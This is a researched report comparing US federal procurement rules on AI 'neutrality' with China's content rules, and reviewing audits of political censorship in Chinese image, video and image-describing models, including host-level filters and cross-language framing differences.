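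If the Department of Energy finds a material failure, it sends written notice and sets a period to correct it. After that, it may withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations, or terminate the contract. The obligations apply to subcontractors at every tier.

The clause applies to all "AI Systems" supplied under a contract, and the letter's definition of generative AI includes images, audio and video. As worded, the clause would require image generators to meet the neutrality test, a broader requirement than OMB's. But the accompanying instructions let the department decide which models other than language models the policy covers, so contracting officers may read the clause more narrowly. The letter also excludes, for now, the management and operating contracts through which companies and universities run most of the department's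 laboratories.

### The General Services Administration's retreat

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through, so its wording could apply to far more vendors than the Energy Department's. The GSA's wording went through several versions during 2026, and the language on neutrality became weaker.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI systems. It named DEI as an ideological dogma and lacked the order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily find. The government could test systems with its own benchmarks without disclosing them. A vendor whose contract ended for breach of the principles would pay reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap.

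The same GSA draft barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though it could not force a vendor to retrain a model. Read literally, this might have barred an image generator sold to an agency from refusing to depict real politicians because of its maker's policy. China's standard also limits refusals, but the GSA draft targeted only refusals based on a company's own policies.

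In June the agency published a revised proposal that applied only to language models. The revision removed the reference to DEI, capped the vendor's liability and required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination, according to a law firm's alert, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the ban on partisan judgments became more specific. It now listed the methods a contractor must not use to embed them, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), reference documents and system prompts (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). A contractor that only wrote the instructions for someone else's model would have been responsible for the political content of those instructions.

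Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that more than 75 comments followed. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's system. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, argued that most of its members only integrate or use models and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The software industry group BSA considered the principles infeasible to implement as drafted. These groups have a commercial interest in lighter duties, but their point about control is sound. A reseller can change a system prompt and add a filter, but it can't inspect a closed model's training data.

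GSA then made large concessions in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty. Liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order, so a vendor that lost a $4 million order would owe at most $1 million.

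The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time, so a vendor could lose business over a quality that the clause barely defines. M-26-04 also remains in force and requires each agency to include the principles in its own solicitations. An agency that buys through GSA presumably has to add its own neutrality terms.

The clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. An image generator built into such a product could fall under the clause, but a standalone one seems to be outside its scope.

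### The Pentagon's objectivity benchmarks

The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 bans models with DEI-related "ideological 'tuning'", according to Defense One (2026). In the strategy memo, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to make them a primary criterion for purchases. Hegseth also wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

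The same article includes the objection that objectivity is hard to define for tasks such as judging an adversary's intentions. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, likewise criticises using an undefined criterion as a primary purchasing standard. A benchmark of settled historical facts would avoid most of this difficulty but miss most political slant.

On 20 October 2026, a day after GSA's weaker clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent buyers three templates for applying the order and M-26-04. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Tenaglia called compliance mandatory. One template helps an office choose which disclosures to request, another gives instructions for vendors' submissions, and the third supplies contract language. Buyers may adapt all three to the risk of a purchase, so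 the neutrality condition will probably be stricter in some contracts than in others.

### Foreign models and other governments' rules

The American rules also treat other governments' mandates as a possible source of bias. The longer disclosure list in M-26-04 includes any training done outside the United States and any change made to comply with another government's regulation. A vendor selling a product built on Alibaba's Qwen might have to report that Qwen was trained to satisfy Chinese content rules. A vendor would also have to disclose changes made to comply with the laws of friendly governments, such as a European law.

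GSA initially proposed banning all foreign AI systems and components from its contracts. The June proposal replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and subject to U.S. law. Letson and colleagues explain that entities directed or controlled by an adversary government could not develop or operate the core model. The federal list of foreign adversaries includes China. Contractors would also have had to give 30 days' notice before changing a model to comply with any foreign law or policy.

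These limits depend on who controls a model and can be applied without auditing its answers. They would apply equally to a Chinese model that described "Tank Man" fully and one that left out the protest. But political content is part of the reason for the limits. In its request for comments, GSA raised the risk that a foreign owner could covertly change a model's outputs.

The final clause relaxes the rules for open models. Will reports that contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. Open-weight models do not get this exception, so the requirements still apply to the best-known downloadable Chinese models, which come without their training data. The distinction is reasonable with regard to political content, because a buyer could check published training data to see whether a developer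 had removed an event from it, which the weights alone don't reveal directly.

### Whether neutrality is itself a position

Supporters of the order can argue that it requires no belief. The neutrality principle applies to every partisan judgment and mentions DEI only as an example. A user can still ask for any political view, and a developer can disclose its own. The government is also spending public money, and an official who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers can reasonably expect one that resembles them. On this view, the rule stops companies from inserting opinions nobody requested, and the truth-seeking principle protects a model that reports unwelcome findings accurately.

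The best argument against the order is that its list of concepts is one-sided. If an official asks whether unconscious bias affects hiring, a model that summarises the evidence for such an effect has incorporated a concept on the list, while a model that dismisses the idea has not. A vendor that wants the contract therefore has a reason to make its model lean towards dismissal or say as little as possible. The order names no conservative idea that would create the opposite pressure. And since the agency that buys the model also judges its neutrality, the administration's own view of what counts as ideology could become the test.

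Supporters have the stronger case on pictures of real people, for whom there is a historical record, but critics of the order itself have the stronger case on the concepts it lists. The order doesn't strictly require a position, since no model has to deny systemic racism, but its warnings to vendors cover one side of several disputes.

Their case is weaker against the rules that agencies apply. Vought restated the neutrality principle without "such as DEI", and the Energy Department's clause protects every viewpoint equally. But that breadth means a default answer stating that the Holocaust happened puts deniers' viewpoint at a disadvantage. The duty to be accurate would surely prevail there, but the clause doesn't rank accuracy above neutrality, and less clear cases are common. China's Interim Measures similarly leave conflicts between accuracy and the national image unresolved.

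Vague duties of this kind could also change how models describe photographs. A vendor worried about neutrality might instruct a model to describe the crowd and placards at a march against police racism without saying what the march was about. The answer would pass most prompt-pair tests, especially if the model described opposing marches the same way, but it would leave out the march's purpose even though the rule demands truthfulness.

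### A purchase condition and a licence to operate

A popular chatbot that fails the Chinese government's review cannot lawfully serve the mainland public, whereas an American company that fails an agency's neutrality test loses that agency as a customer. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models sold to private customers work. An American who dislikes the version the government buys can therefore use a different one, while a Chinese user's lawful alternatives have all gone through the same review.

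A company can comply with the condition by maintaining a separate government version or by changing its model for everyone. It will choose whichever would cost it less, as long as that cost is below its expected profit from federal sales. The condition therefore affects the public's models only if changing the model for everyone is the cheaper option. If both options would cost more than the expected profit, the company will give up the federal business. Some companies have already warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts, as Will reports.

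S is small when a few lines of system instructions are enough to meet the condition, because the public's model need not change. S is much larger when the condition covers training data and fine-tuning, as GSA's June proposal did, because the company might have to train and test a second set of weights. Companies would then have had more reason to give everyone the government's version. A separate compliant version for officials would not help a company that needs a licence to serve the public.

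An audit could look for spillover by comparing the government and public versions of a company's model, or by giving the same prompts to models released before and after the order. The second comparison would be hard to interpret because companies change many other things between releases.

The table compares the American rules with China's. Governments not listed may also have requirements of this kind.

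| Jurisdiction and rule | Legal force | Required or forbidden | Images covered? | Penalty | Has an audit measured an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | Binding regulation for public services, with a recommended standard that supports filing | Must uphold core socialist values; no subversion, separatism or harm to the national image | Yes, generated images; providers also screen uploads | Forced correction, penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, blocking of foreign services | Audits have measured differences between Chinese and foreign models, not the effect of the rules alone |
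| United States: Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Binding on agencies; reaches companies through contracts | Truthful answers; no undisclosed partisan judgments; disclosure of documents | Image-reading models that answer in text, yes; generators "where practicable" | Termination and decommissioning costs | None known |
| United States: Energy Department clause | Contract term | No default favour or disfavour towards any party, ideology or viewpoint | Yes on its wording, though the department may apply it more narrowly | Withheld payment, suspension, poor performance record, termination | None known |
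| United States: GSA clause | Contract term since 19 October 2026 | Reasonable efforts at factual, objective answers; government tests for ideological content | Apparently only within products built on a language model | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs up to 25% of the order | None known |

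## Reports of blocked prompts in image and video generators

No published audit has measured how the American rules affect models. The evidence on Chinese image generators goes back to 2022, and most of it comes from journalists and users who tried a few prompts and reported the errors. These reports are good evidence that particular products blocked political subjects, but much weaker evidence of why they did so.

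### Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG

The Chinese search company Baidu released a demo of its image generator ERNIE-ViLG in late August 2022. One Chinese video creator found that it drew Chinese celebrities, food and historical figures more accurately than the American generator DALL-E 2. But it would not draw Tiananmen Square. *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* reports that in MIT Technology Review's tests, the demo also rejected the names of Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and Baidu's founder, Robin Li, as well as the word "revolution" and the phrase "climb walls", a Chinese metaphor for using a VPN.

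These blocks appear to come from a word filter. The demo accepted "democracy" and "government" alone but rejected "democracy Middle East" and "British government". A picture of the British government would not obviously break any Chinese rule, so a crude list of word combinations explains the rejections better than a judgement about the picture does. The original error message read "Sensitive words found". By 12 September Baidu had replaced it with a vaguer message that the content did not meet "relevant rules".

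It is less clear who put the words on the list. Baidu had published no content policy for the generator and declined to comment. No known government rule forbids images of Robin Li, so Baidu probably added that name itself. According to the magazine, Chinese social media companies usually compile their own lists, based on both government instructions and their own decisions. Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023) found more than 60,000 censorship rules across eight search platforms. Baidu built the generator's filter before the deep synthesis rules and the Interim Measures took effect, but China already heavily censored references to the 1989 massacre.

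The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI* reported that Western generators accepted "democracy" and "Tian'anmen Square" at the time. However, Midjourney, an American service, banned the word "Jinping", though it drew Joe Biden.

ERNIE-ViLG is now history, and nobody appears to have published a retest of the 2022 prompts on a current Baidu product.

### A Russian generator and the war in Ukraine

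The most thorough of the older tests compared Midjourney with Kandinsky, a generator from the majority state-owned Russian bank Sber. In March 2024, Makhortykh and Bareikytė gave both models the same 246 prompts (*Generic visuality of war?*, 2025). For each of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns, six prompts asked for a professional photo of the place under attack, occupied or liberated, by either Russia or NATO. The NATO scenarios were fictional, and the researchers included them because such claims appear in Russian disinformation.

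Midjourney produced pictures for every prompt, while Kandinsky blocked 49%. The researchers also planned prompts with Ukraine as the acting party but dropped them because Kandinsky rejected any prompt containing the word "Ukraine".

Kandinsky blocked every request for a Russian attack but drew some attacks by NATO, so an ordinary rule against violent pictures can't be the whole explanation. Russian law forbids defaming the army, which can include saying that Russia occupies a place instead of liberating it. That doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because Kandinsky drew some cities "occupied by Russia" and blocked some "liberated by Russia", the Kremlin's wording. Only the city changed within each type of prompt, so the filter may have reacted to particular city names, or a check on the finished pictures may have stopped some of them.

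Someone who saw only the finished pictures, and not the blocked prompts, could easily have concluded that Midjourney, the American model, was the censored one. It drew Mariupol and Popasna under Russian occupation as intact cities with Orthodox churches, although the Russian army had destroyed both. Kandinsky's pictures were mostly gloomy, and ruins made up more than 70% of the content that the researchers coded in them.

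Makhortykh and Bareikytė caution that their results may not describe the current models. They also warn against generalising from differences between individual prompts, because a generator's output is partly random.

### Kuaishou's Kling

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, opened its video generator Kling to anyone with an email address in July 2024. According to Digital Trends, TechCrunch soon reported that Kling would not make videos on certain political subjects. Digital Watch's *China's new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship* lists three prompts that returned errors: "Democracy in China", "Chinese President Xi Jinping" and "Tiananmen Square protests". It describes the block as acting on the prompt, which makes this another filter on words.

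The case for government influence is stronger here than with ERNIE-ViLG, because by the time of this case the Interim Measures were in force and the CAC was testing Chinese models. Digital Watch therefore calls government pressure the likely cause.

The reports don't include comparisons that would show whether Kling blocked these subjects only when they concerned China. A tester could have tried "Democracy in France", a video of the American president, and protests in a square in another country. If Kling had also rejected the American president, the block on Xi might have reflected a general rule against depicting real politicians. Kling also accepted pictures as input, but the reported errors all involved typed prompts.

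### Uploaded pictures in Magi-1 and Hailuo

Magi-1, from the Chinese start-up Sand AI, turns a still picture into a video. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the hosted version of Magi-1 rejected uploaded pictures of Xi Jinping, "Tank Man" and the Taiwanese flag. It rejected them even after the files were renamed, so the service can't have been relying on file names. TechCrunch also reported that Hailuo, a video service from the Chinese company MiniMax, rejected pictures of Xi.

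This points to a recognition filter, which checks what an uploaded picture contains. The filter might compare each upload with a list of known pictures or use a classifier trained to recognise a face, flag or scene. If a service rejected a photograph of Xi taken that morning, a list probably wouldn't explain it, because the photograph would be too new to be on one.

The flag is the most informative of Magi-1's three rejections. A company might block a president's face to prevent deepfakes and a picture of tanks under a rule on violence, but neither reason applies to a flag. A tester would still need to upload other flags as controls to confirm that the block was political.

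Repeated trials matter for the same reason. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 10% of harmless pictures. A single rejected flag would then be weak evidence. If the service rejected five different pictures of the flag, the probability of five independent mistakes would be

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because a filter that misreads one picture of a flag may misread the next for the same reason. Flags with similar colours would show whether that was happening.

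Sand AI also published Magi-1's weights, so someone with powerful enough hardware could have tested the same pictures on a downloaded copy to see whether the hosted service, rather than the model itself, was blocking them. No one seems to have published such a comparison, and it is unclear whether Magi-1 and Hailuo still reject these pictures.

### Pictures that leave out the subject

A generator can also accept a request and draw something else. Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of its image generator Qwen-Image on 4 August 2025 (Qwen, 2025). A user who used a public demo to request a poster of "Tank Man" in Tiananmen Square got pictures of a uniformed soldier on a tank with a red star.

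The pictures may be propaganda, as the user said, but a model that had never learned the nickname "tank man" would probably draw much the same thing, because the words describe a man with a tank. The user also reported that the demo produced a picture when prompted about the massacre, so it apparently didn't block every prompt on the subject.

Running the downloaded weights without a filter would show whether the gap was in the model itself, but not whether Alibaba had removed the relevant photographs from the training data or never had many of them. A small training set lacks pictures of all kinds of subjects, so a fair comparison would use foreign events that are about as famous. Baidu, for example, trained ERNIE-ViLG on 145 million captioned pictures, compared with 650 million for DALL-E 2.

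| Cause | What the user gets | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter on the prompt | An error, usually before generation starts | The same words fail every time, even in harmless requests, while similar requests about other countries succeed |
| Recognition filter on an upload | An error, whatever the file name or accompanying text | Several different pictures of the subject fail, while similar pictures of other subjects pass |
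| Gap in what the model can draw | A picture without the subject | The downloaded weights fail in the same way with no filter running, but draw comparable subjects well |

Checks on finished pictures and automatic rewriting of prompts can produce similar results. A check may block one attempt and pass the next, because each picture is different. If rewriting drops the subject from the prompt, the model will seem unable to draw it. Some services return the rewritten prompt, so testers can check whether this happened.

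These observations don't show who wanted the subject blocked. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts about China written in Simplified Chinese, with up to 25 attempts at each. An image generator can therefore block a large share of prompts about Chinese politics without a Chinese mandate.

A model can score well on a safety benchmark because it filters unsafe content or because it is bad at producing it. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests models that make video from a picture and a text prompt, and one of its ten categories of unsafe content is "Celebrity and Political Sensitivity". The open model Open-Sora-Plan scored well in that category and poorly on sexual content. It may have been avoiding political material, or it may just draw politicians badly. The two commercial models were safer overall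 than the three open ones, which *SafeGen-Bench* attributes to the guardrails that companies usually add.

### Chinese generators in 2026

The video generators Kling 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 went viral in early 2026. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* reports that many Chinese models tend to avoid subversive content and that AI videos on Chinese social media rarely show political dissent. Videos mocking the United States, such as a fake live recording of American soldiers arresting Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, circulate without much trouble.

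These are one writer's impressions from browsing, mostly of what people can find on social media. The generators may block dissent, but platforms also delete videos, and users may avoid making them. The CAC had just announced the removal of more than 540,000 illicit AI items from Douyin, WeChat and Weibo. Not all the clips come from Chinese models, since videos made with OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are also popular there.

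ByteDance has changed Seedance's safeguards for reasons that have little to do with politics. According to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, it temporarily restricted some features within three days of release, after a content creator showed that the model could recreate his voice and office from a single photo. It added more safeguards after a copyright dispute with the Motion Picture Association, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). If Seedance rejected a photograph of a politician, a tester would have to rule out a general restriction on people's likenesses before attributing the rejection to politics. The tester would also need to record the date, because the result could change within days.

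Research on text models in 2026 handles these problems more carefully. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares models' compliance on benign prompts with their compliance on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. It attributes part of the Chinese models' low compliance to blocks by the provider rather than refusals by the models themselves. The benign prompts serve as a control, as control images would in a test of generators.

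*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) came across a similar filter while testing models on questions about company reports. The Chinese company Moonshot offers its model Kimi K2.6 through its own service, which blocked 20 questions, although the same model had refused none through an intermediary. Two of the blocked questions were about the clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose annual report mentions business disruptions from protests in Hong Kong. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. If image filters make mistakes this often, a report based on one rejected upload could easily be wrong about why it was rejected.

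No one seems to have published a comparable test of a current Chinese image or video generator, with repeated trials, controls and a comparison between the hosted service and the weights. Outsiders can no longer make that comparison for some products. Qwen-Image's original weights are public, but Alibaba has not released any for version 3.0, according to *Qwen Image 3.0*, so they can test that version only through hosted services.

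## A test of how hosted models describe sensitive photographs

In December 2025, Ryan and colleagues published a controlled test of models that describe pictures. They tested six models, four of them Chinese, on 200 pictures. They ran two of the Chinese models on two hosts each to see whether refusals came from the model or from the company running it.

### How the test worked

The researchers chose 160 of the pictures because they expected them to trigger censorship. These covered 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square massacre (20 pictures), Taiwan's sovereignty (20) and the 2019 Hong Kong protests (19). Other topics included Tibetan independence, the Uyghurs, Party leaders, Covid-19, the Great Leap Forward (Mao's economic campaign of 1958 to 1962, which led to a famine) and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999.

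The other 40 pictures were controls. Twenty showed political scenes that are not sensitive in China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. Ten were neutral pictures related to China, including pictures of Xi Jinping at international events, and ten had positive associations, such as propaganda posters.

The Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, Zhipu's GLM 4.5V, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL and DeepSeek VL2. The American models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, which the study calls ChatGPT. The two extra hosts brought the total to eight configurations.

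The prompt asked for a few sentences that went "beyond surface details" to the picture's likely context, meaning or significance. A model that only listed the visible objects had therefore ignored part of the request, which makes omissions easier to spot. The researchers asked in English, in Simplified Chinese (the script used on the mainland) and in Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). They ran everything three times, which gave

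200 pictures × 3 languages × 8 configurations × 3 runs = 14,400 answers.

That number overstates the amount of independent evidence. Where a service allowed it, the researchers fixed the random seed and set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely next token. Three runs with those settings should be nearly identical. GPT-5 accepted neither setting, so its runs could vary more.

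### The same models on different hosts

The response rate is the share of prompts for which a model gave some description of the picture. DeepSeek, Ernie, ChatGPT and Gemini answered nearly every prompt in all three languages. The rates for Qwen and GLM depended heavily on the host.

| Model and host | Sensitive pictures answered | What the user got otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen through Novita (US-based) | 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese, 65% in Traditional Chinese | Almost always a refusal in words |
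| Qwen through Alibaba Cloud International | Under 30% | Typically an error message |
| GLM through Parasail (US-based) | Nearly all | Too few refusals to matter |
| GLM through Z.AI, its developer's service | None on Party leaders or Uyghur protests; under 30% on five other topics | A blank, with "sensitive" as the reason for stopping |

Qwen answered 98%, 80% and 65% of the sensitive prompts in the three languages on the American host, an average of 81%. It answered fewer than 30% through Alibaba. Both hosts offered the same model, so something outside the weights must account for most of the gap of more than 50 percentage points.

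The error messages suggest a provider filter. Some referred to the input data and others to the output data. Qianwen's documentation lists the same messages and describes a check that runs on every request without customers having to switch it on, covering both uploaded pictures and the model's analysis of them. Where the message concerned the output, the picture had passed the input check and the model had begun to answer before the filter stopped it.

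GLM described almost every picture on the American host, so the blank replies came from Z.AI's service, not from the weights. The company's API reference, *Chat Completion*, lists "sensitive" as one reason a reply may end. But the response rate only measures whether GLM described a picture, so it doesn't show that the weights are free of political training.

Qwen's remaining refusals on the American host probably come from the weights. In each run of 160 sensitive pictures, Qwen failed to answer for about 3 in English, 32 in Simplified Chinese and 56 in Traditional Chinese. An American host has no obvious reason to add a filter that blocks a picture in Chinese but allows it in English, and a filter would normally return an error, not a polite refusal. The pictures were the same each time, so a failure to recognise them doesn't explain the difference between languages.

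Some of the responses recorded as refusals might count as state-aligned framing under a different scheme. Ryan and colleagues recorded a refusal if a model responded to a picture of a protest banner by denying that Uyghurs had disappeared, without describing the picture. Yang and colleagues score refusal and framing separately in their later, larger test.

Alibaba's platform has data centres in Singapore and Beijing, and the researchers could not tell which one handled their requests. They confirmed that GLM's servers were in Singapore. The American and Chinese hosts differed in both location and ownership, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Ownership seems the more likely cause, because a company can apply its own filter in any country.

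### Why the hosts blocked foreign protests

Through Alibaba, Qwen answered only 85% of the control prompts featuring protests outside China, such as the Black Lives Matter marches and the 2020 Indian farmers' protest. It answered every control prompt in all three groups through the American host. GLM also left a substantial share of the controls unanswered on Z.AI's service. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the hosts' filters treat protest itself as sensitive, regardless of country.

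One of Alibaba's products works in roughly this way. Alibaba Cloud publishes the labels that its image moderation service can attach to an uploaded picture. One label, filed under violence, covers "crowd gatherings or protests". Others cover candles, police uniforms, foreign leaders, national flags and "sensitive historical events". A photograph of a candlelit vigil with police nearby could trigger several labels, wherever it was taken. However, customers have to request this service, and there is no evidence that the test pictures passed through it.

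The filter presumably recognised particular faces, symbols or words on banners as well as crowds. If it had reacted only to protest crowds, it would have blocked the foreign marches about as often as the Chinese ones. Alibaba Cloud's list has separate labels for text inside a picture, including nicknames for political leaders.

The 85% figure is also imprecise because the group had only 20 pictures. If they were a random sample of such photographs, and each counted once, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. Some of the neutral controls showed Xi, which makes them poor controls for Z.AI's service, because it returned nothing for any picture in the Party leadership group.

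### Counting words

To look for omissions, the researchers compiled English and Chinese keywords for each topic and measured the share of each model's answers that contained each keyword. They excluded Qwen's answers through Alibaba and GLM's through Z.AI because refusals left too few answers to compare.

When shown pictures related to the Tiananmen massacre, all four Chinese models consistently avoided words for the crackdown and for the protesters' aims, such as "reform", and even the word "Beijing". ChatGPT and Gemini used these words more often. Ernie, GLM and Qwen tended instead to use words such as "order" and "unity". On Taiwan, Qwen and Ernie used "One China" and similar terms far more often than the American models did.

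The results for Falun Gong were more mixed. All the models mentioned forced labour and organ harvesting at similar rates. Gemini was more than twice as likely as any other model, including ChatGPT, to mention China's persecution of the movement, while Qwen and Ernie more often used words such as "cult" and "propaganda".

These counts depend on which words the researchers chose, and they don't reflect how a model used them. "Falun Gong is a cult" and "Beijing calls Falun Gong a cult" both count as one use of "cult", but only the first endorses the official position. A model that failed to recognise Tiananmen Square would also leave out "crackdown" and "reform", so the absence of those words doesn't prove that a model is withholding information.

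To help with that last problem, the researchers searched for a second list of words, such as "careful" and "avoid", in the answers and in any reasoning that a model wrote out first. Qwen and Ernie were among the models least likely to mention the Tiananmen crackdown or the protesters' demands, and they were the most explicit about needing to be cautious or follow content guidelines. A model that reasons about how carefully to treat a picture has evidently recognised that it is sensitive.

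Length could exaggerate this result, however. If a word has a 2% chance of appearing in any sentence, the chance that it appears at least once in n sentences is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 10% for 5 sentences and 64% for 50. A model that writes long reasoning would therefore score higher on caution even if it were no more cautious per sentence.

### Measuring the distance between answers

The last measure compares whole answers. A separate language model turns each answer into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together even when they are in different languages. The distance between two answers with vectors a and b is

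1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they have nothing in common. Ryan and colleagues compared one model's answers across languages, and different models' answers in the same language. They then subtracted the average distance for the control pictures. For example, if a model's English and Chinese answers were 0.31 apart on Tibet and 0.12 apart on the controls, the adjusted distance would be 0.19.

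Qwen's answers changed most with the language of the question, especially for pictures about the Uyghurs, Falun Gong and Tibet. This probably understates the effect, because the researchers had first removed refusals, which excluded any picture that Qwen described in English but refused to describe in Chinese. Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most consistent, although for ChatGPT and DeepSeek this was partly because they gave simpler descriptions of what was visible.

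The Tibet pictures also produced the largest gap between two models, ChatGPT and Qwen. One picture showed a march and prayer ceremony in support of the Dalai Lama. In English, both models identified the event, and Qwen added more context than ChatGPT, connecting it to a struggle for "Tibetan autonomy, cultural preservation, and human rights". In Traditional Chinese, ChatGPT gave nearly the same answer as in English, while Qwen described the scene briefly and spent most of its answer affirming that China's territory is inviolable. The English answer shows that Qwen could recognise the event and had the facts about it.

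Ernie's description of a photograph of a 2009 Falun Gong protest in London also changed with the language. The English description mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group. The Simplified Chinese description presented the group as a danger to public safety and health and included an instruction to "consciously resist the infiltration of cults".

A model could answer more fully in Chinese than in English. Ernie refused in English to describe portraits of officials who had suddenly lost their posts under Xi, citing "sensitive political content". In Simplified Chinese, it described them and ended by praising the Party's governance. Its Traditional Chinese answer was the least restricted and mentioned the reported suicide of a general, Zhang Yang, in 2017.

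DeepSeek and GLM also tended to reply in Simplified Chinese to questions in Traditional Chinese. Ryan and colleagues attribute this mainly to training data dominated by mainland text, which could also carry official views into a model.

### What a small distance can hide

The researchers showed Qwen a graph of infant mortality in twentieth-century China. In Simplified Chinese, Qwen attributed the deaths during the Great Leap Forward to famine and medical shortages. In English, it emphasised government decisions, including forced collectivisation and unrealistic production quotas, and wrote that they had killed millions. The two answers were only 0.08 apart, despite explaining the deaths differently.

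Ernie and Gemini both described a photograph of the "Goddess of Democracy", the statue that students put up in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The study gives an even smaller distance between these answers, 0.02, and calls them nearly identical. But Gemini's answer ended with the government's violent crackdown, while Ernie's discussed the protesters' demands at length and referred to what followed only as "tragedy".

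A technical limit may explain part of this. The model that produced the vectors, Sentence Transformers' *paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2*, processes only the first 128 tokens of a text by default. Gemini's mention of the crackdown comes more than 140 words into its answer, so the measure left it out unless the researchers raised the limit or split the text. Long answers often give their historical context or verdict at the end, so the limit could have affected many other comparisons.

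Large distances are not reliable signs of censorship either. Qwen's English and Simplified Chinese answers about a Uyghur rights protest were 0.39 apart. The English answer set out the protesters' accusations and China's denial, while the Chinese one dismissed the protesters' signs as "prejudice and lies". DeepSeek's and Gemini's answers about a portrait of Taiwan's former president Tsai Ing-wen were slightly further apart, at 0.43, mainly because Gemini named her and DeepSeek described a person at a desk. The measure is useful for finding pairs of answers to read, but someone has to read them to judge whether they show censorship.

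### Moderation by ChatGPT, and DeepSeek's limits

ChatGPT also showed signs of moderation. It used cautious wording relatively often, and when shown a portrait of the former Chinese president Hu Jintao, it described only a man in formal attire. DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen did the same, while Gemini and GLM identified him. Ryan and colleagues think ChatGPT almost certainly recognised Hu but did not name him because of OpenAI's privacy rules.

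If so, a company's privacy policy led to the same omission that a political rule might have caused in a Chinese model. The portrait alone can't show which reason applied to Qwen or Ernie. Gemini was the least restricted model overall and showed no signs of censorship on any of the study's measures.

DeepSeek's results are hard to interpret because its model was much smaller than the others. It has 27 billion parameters and uses about 4.5 billion of them at a time, compared with 235 billion and 22 billion for Qwen. Ryan and colleagues included it because the company is prominent, but they treat its results as inconclusive. A model that doesn't recognise Tsai would probably describe her without naming her.

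### The system prompt and the funding

Before each question, the researchers told the model its name and developer, for example that it was Ernie from Baidu. They did so because models given this information reasoned more about guidelines and regulations, and they thought this better reflected how the companies intended the models to respond. But this choice also made caution more visible. The researchers do not give response rates without this information, so its effect on the totals is unknown.

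This matters more for comparisons between countries than between hosts, because Qwen and GLM received the same instruction on both hosts. Reminding a model that it comes from Baidu might make it more cautious about Chinese politics, while the equivalent reminder would be unlikely to change Gemini's answer. Many real products tell a model its name, so the setting is plausible, but a test with and without the instruction would have shown whether it affected the results.

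The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, funded the report and promoted it in a press release. *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article on the institute's own site, The Strategist, uses the findings to argue for purchasing rules that exclude politically filtered models. Both organisations therefore had a reason to want clear evidence of censorship.

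That interest could have influenced the choice of pictures and keywords, but it probably did not affect the blanks and error messages, which the hosts' own systems returned. The institute also published the models' answers, its keyword patterns and references to the original pictures, so critics can recount the words with a different list or repeat the test on newer models.

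## A controlled experiment on nine image-reading models

Ryan and colleagues counted refusals and compared vocabulary, but they had no direct measure of whether an answer favoured the official account. Yang and colleagues built such a measure for a larger experiment, published in August 2026. They ran nine open-weight models under identical settings and scored 21,708 answers separately for refusal and state-aligned framing. Because the models are open-weight, provider filters should have had little effect on the results.

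### Pictures, models and tasks

The 200 photographs cover ten topics, including Tibet, Xinjiang, Taiwan's sovereignty, the 2019 Hong Kong protests and Party leaders. About 40% came from Wikimedia. The rest came from news organisations, human rights organisations, and archives documenting deleted posts or detention in Xinjiang. Two coders classed 155 as highly sensitive because their subjects had a record of censorship or state suppression. The other 45, such as the standard portrait of Mao, were political but officially acceptable, and served as controls.

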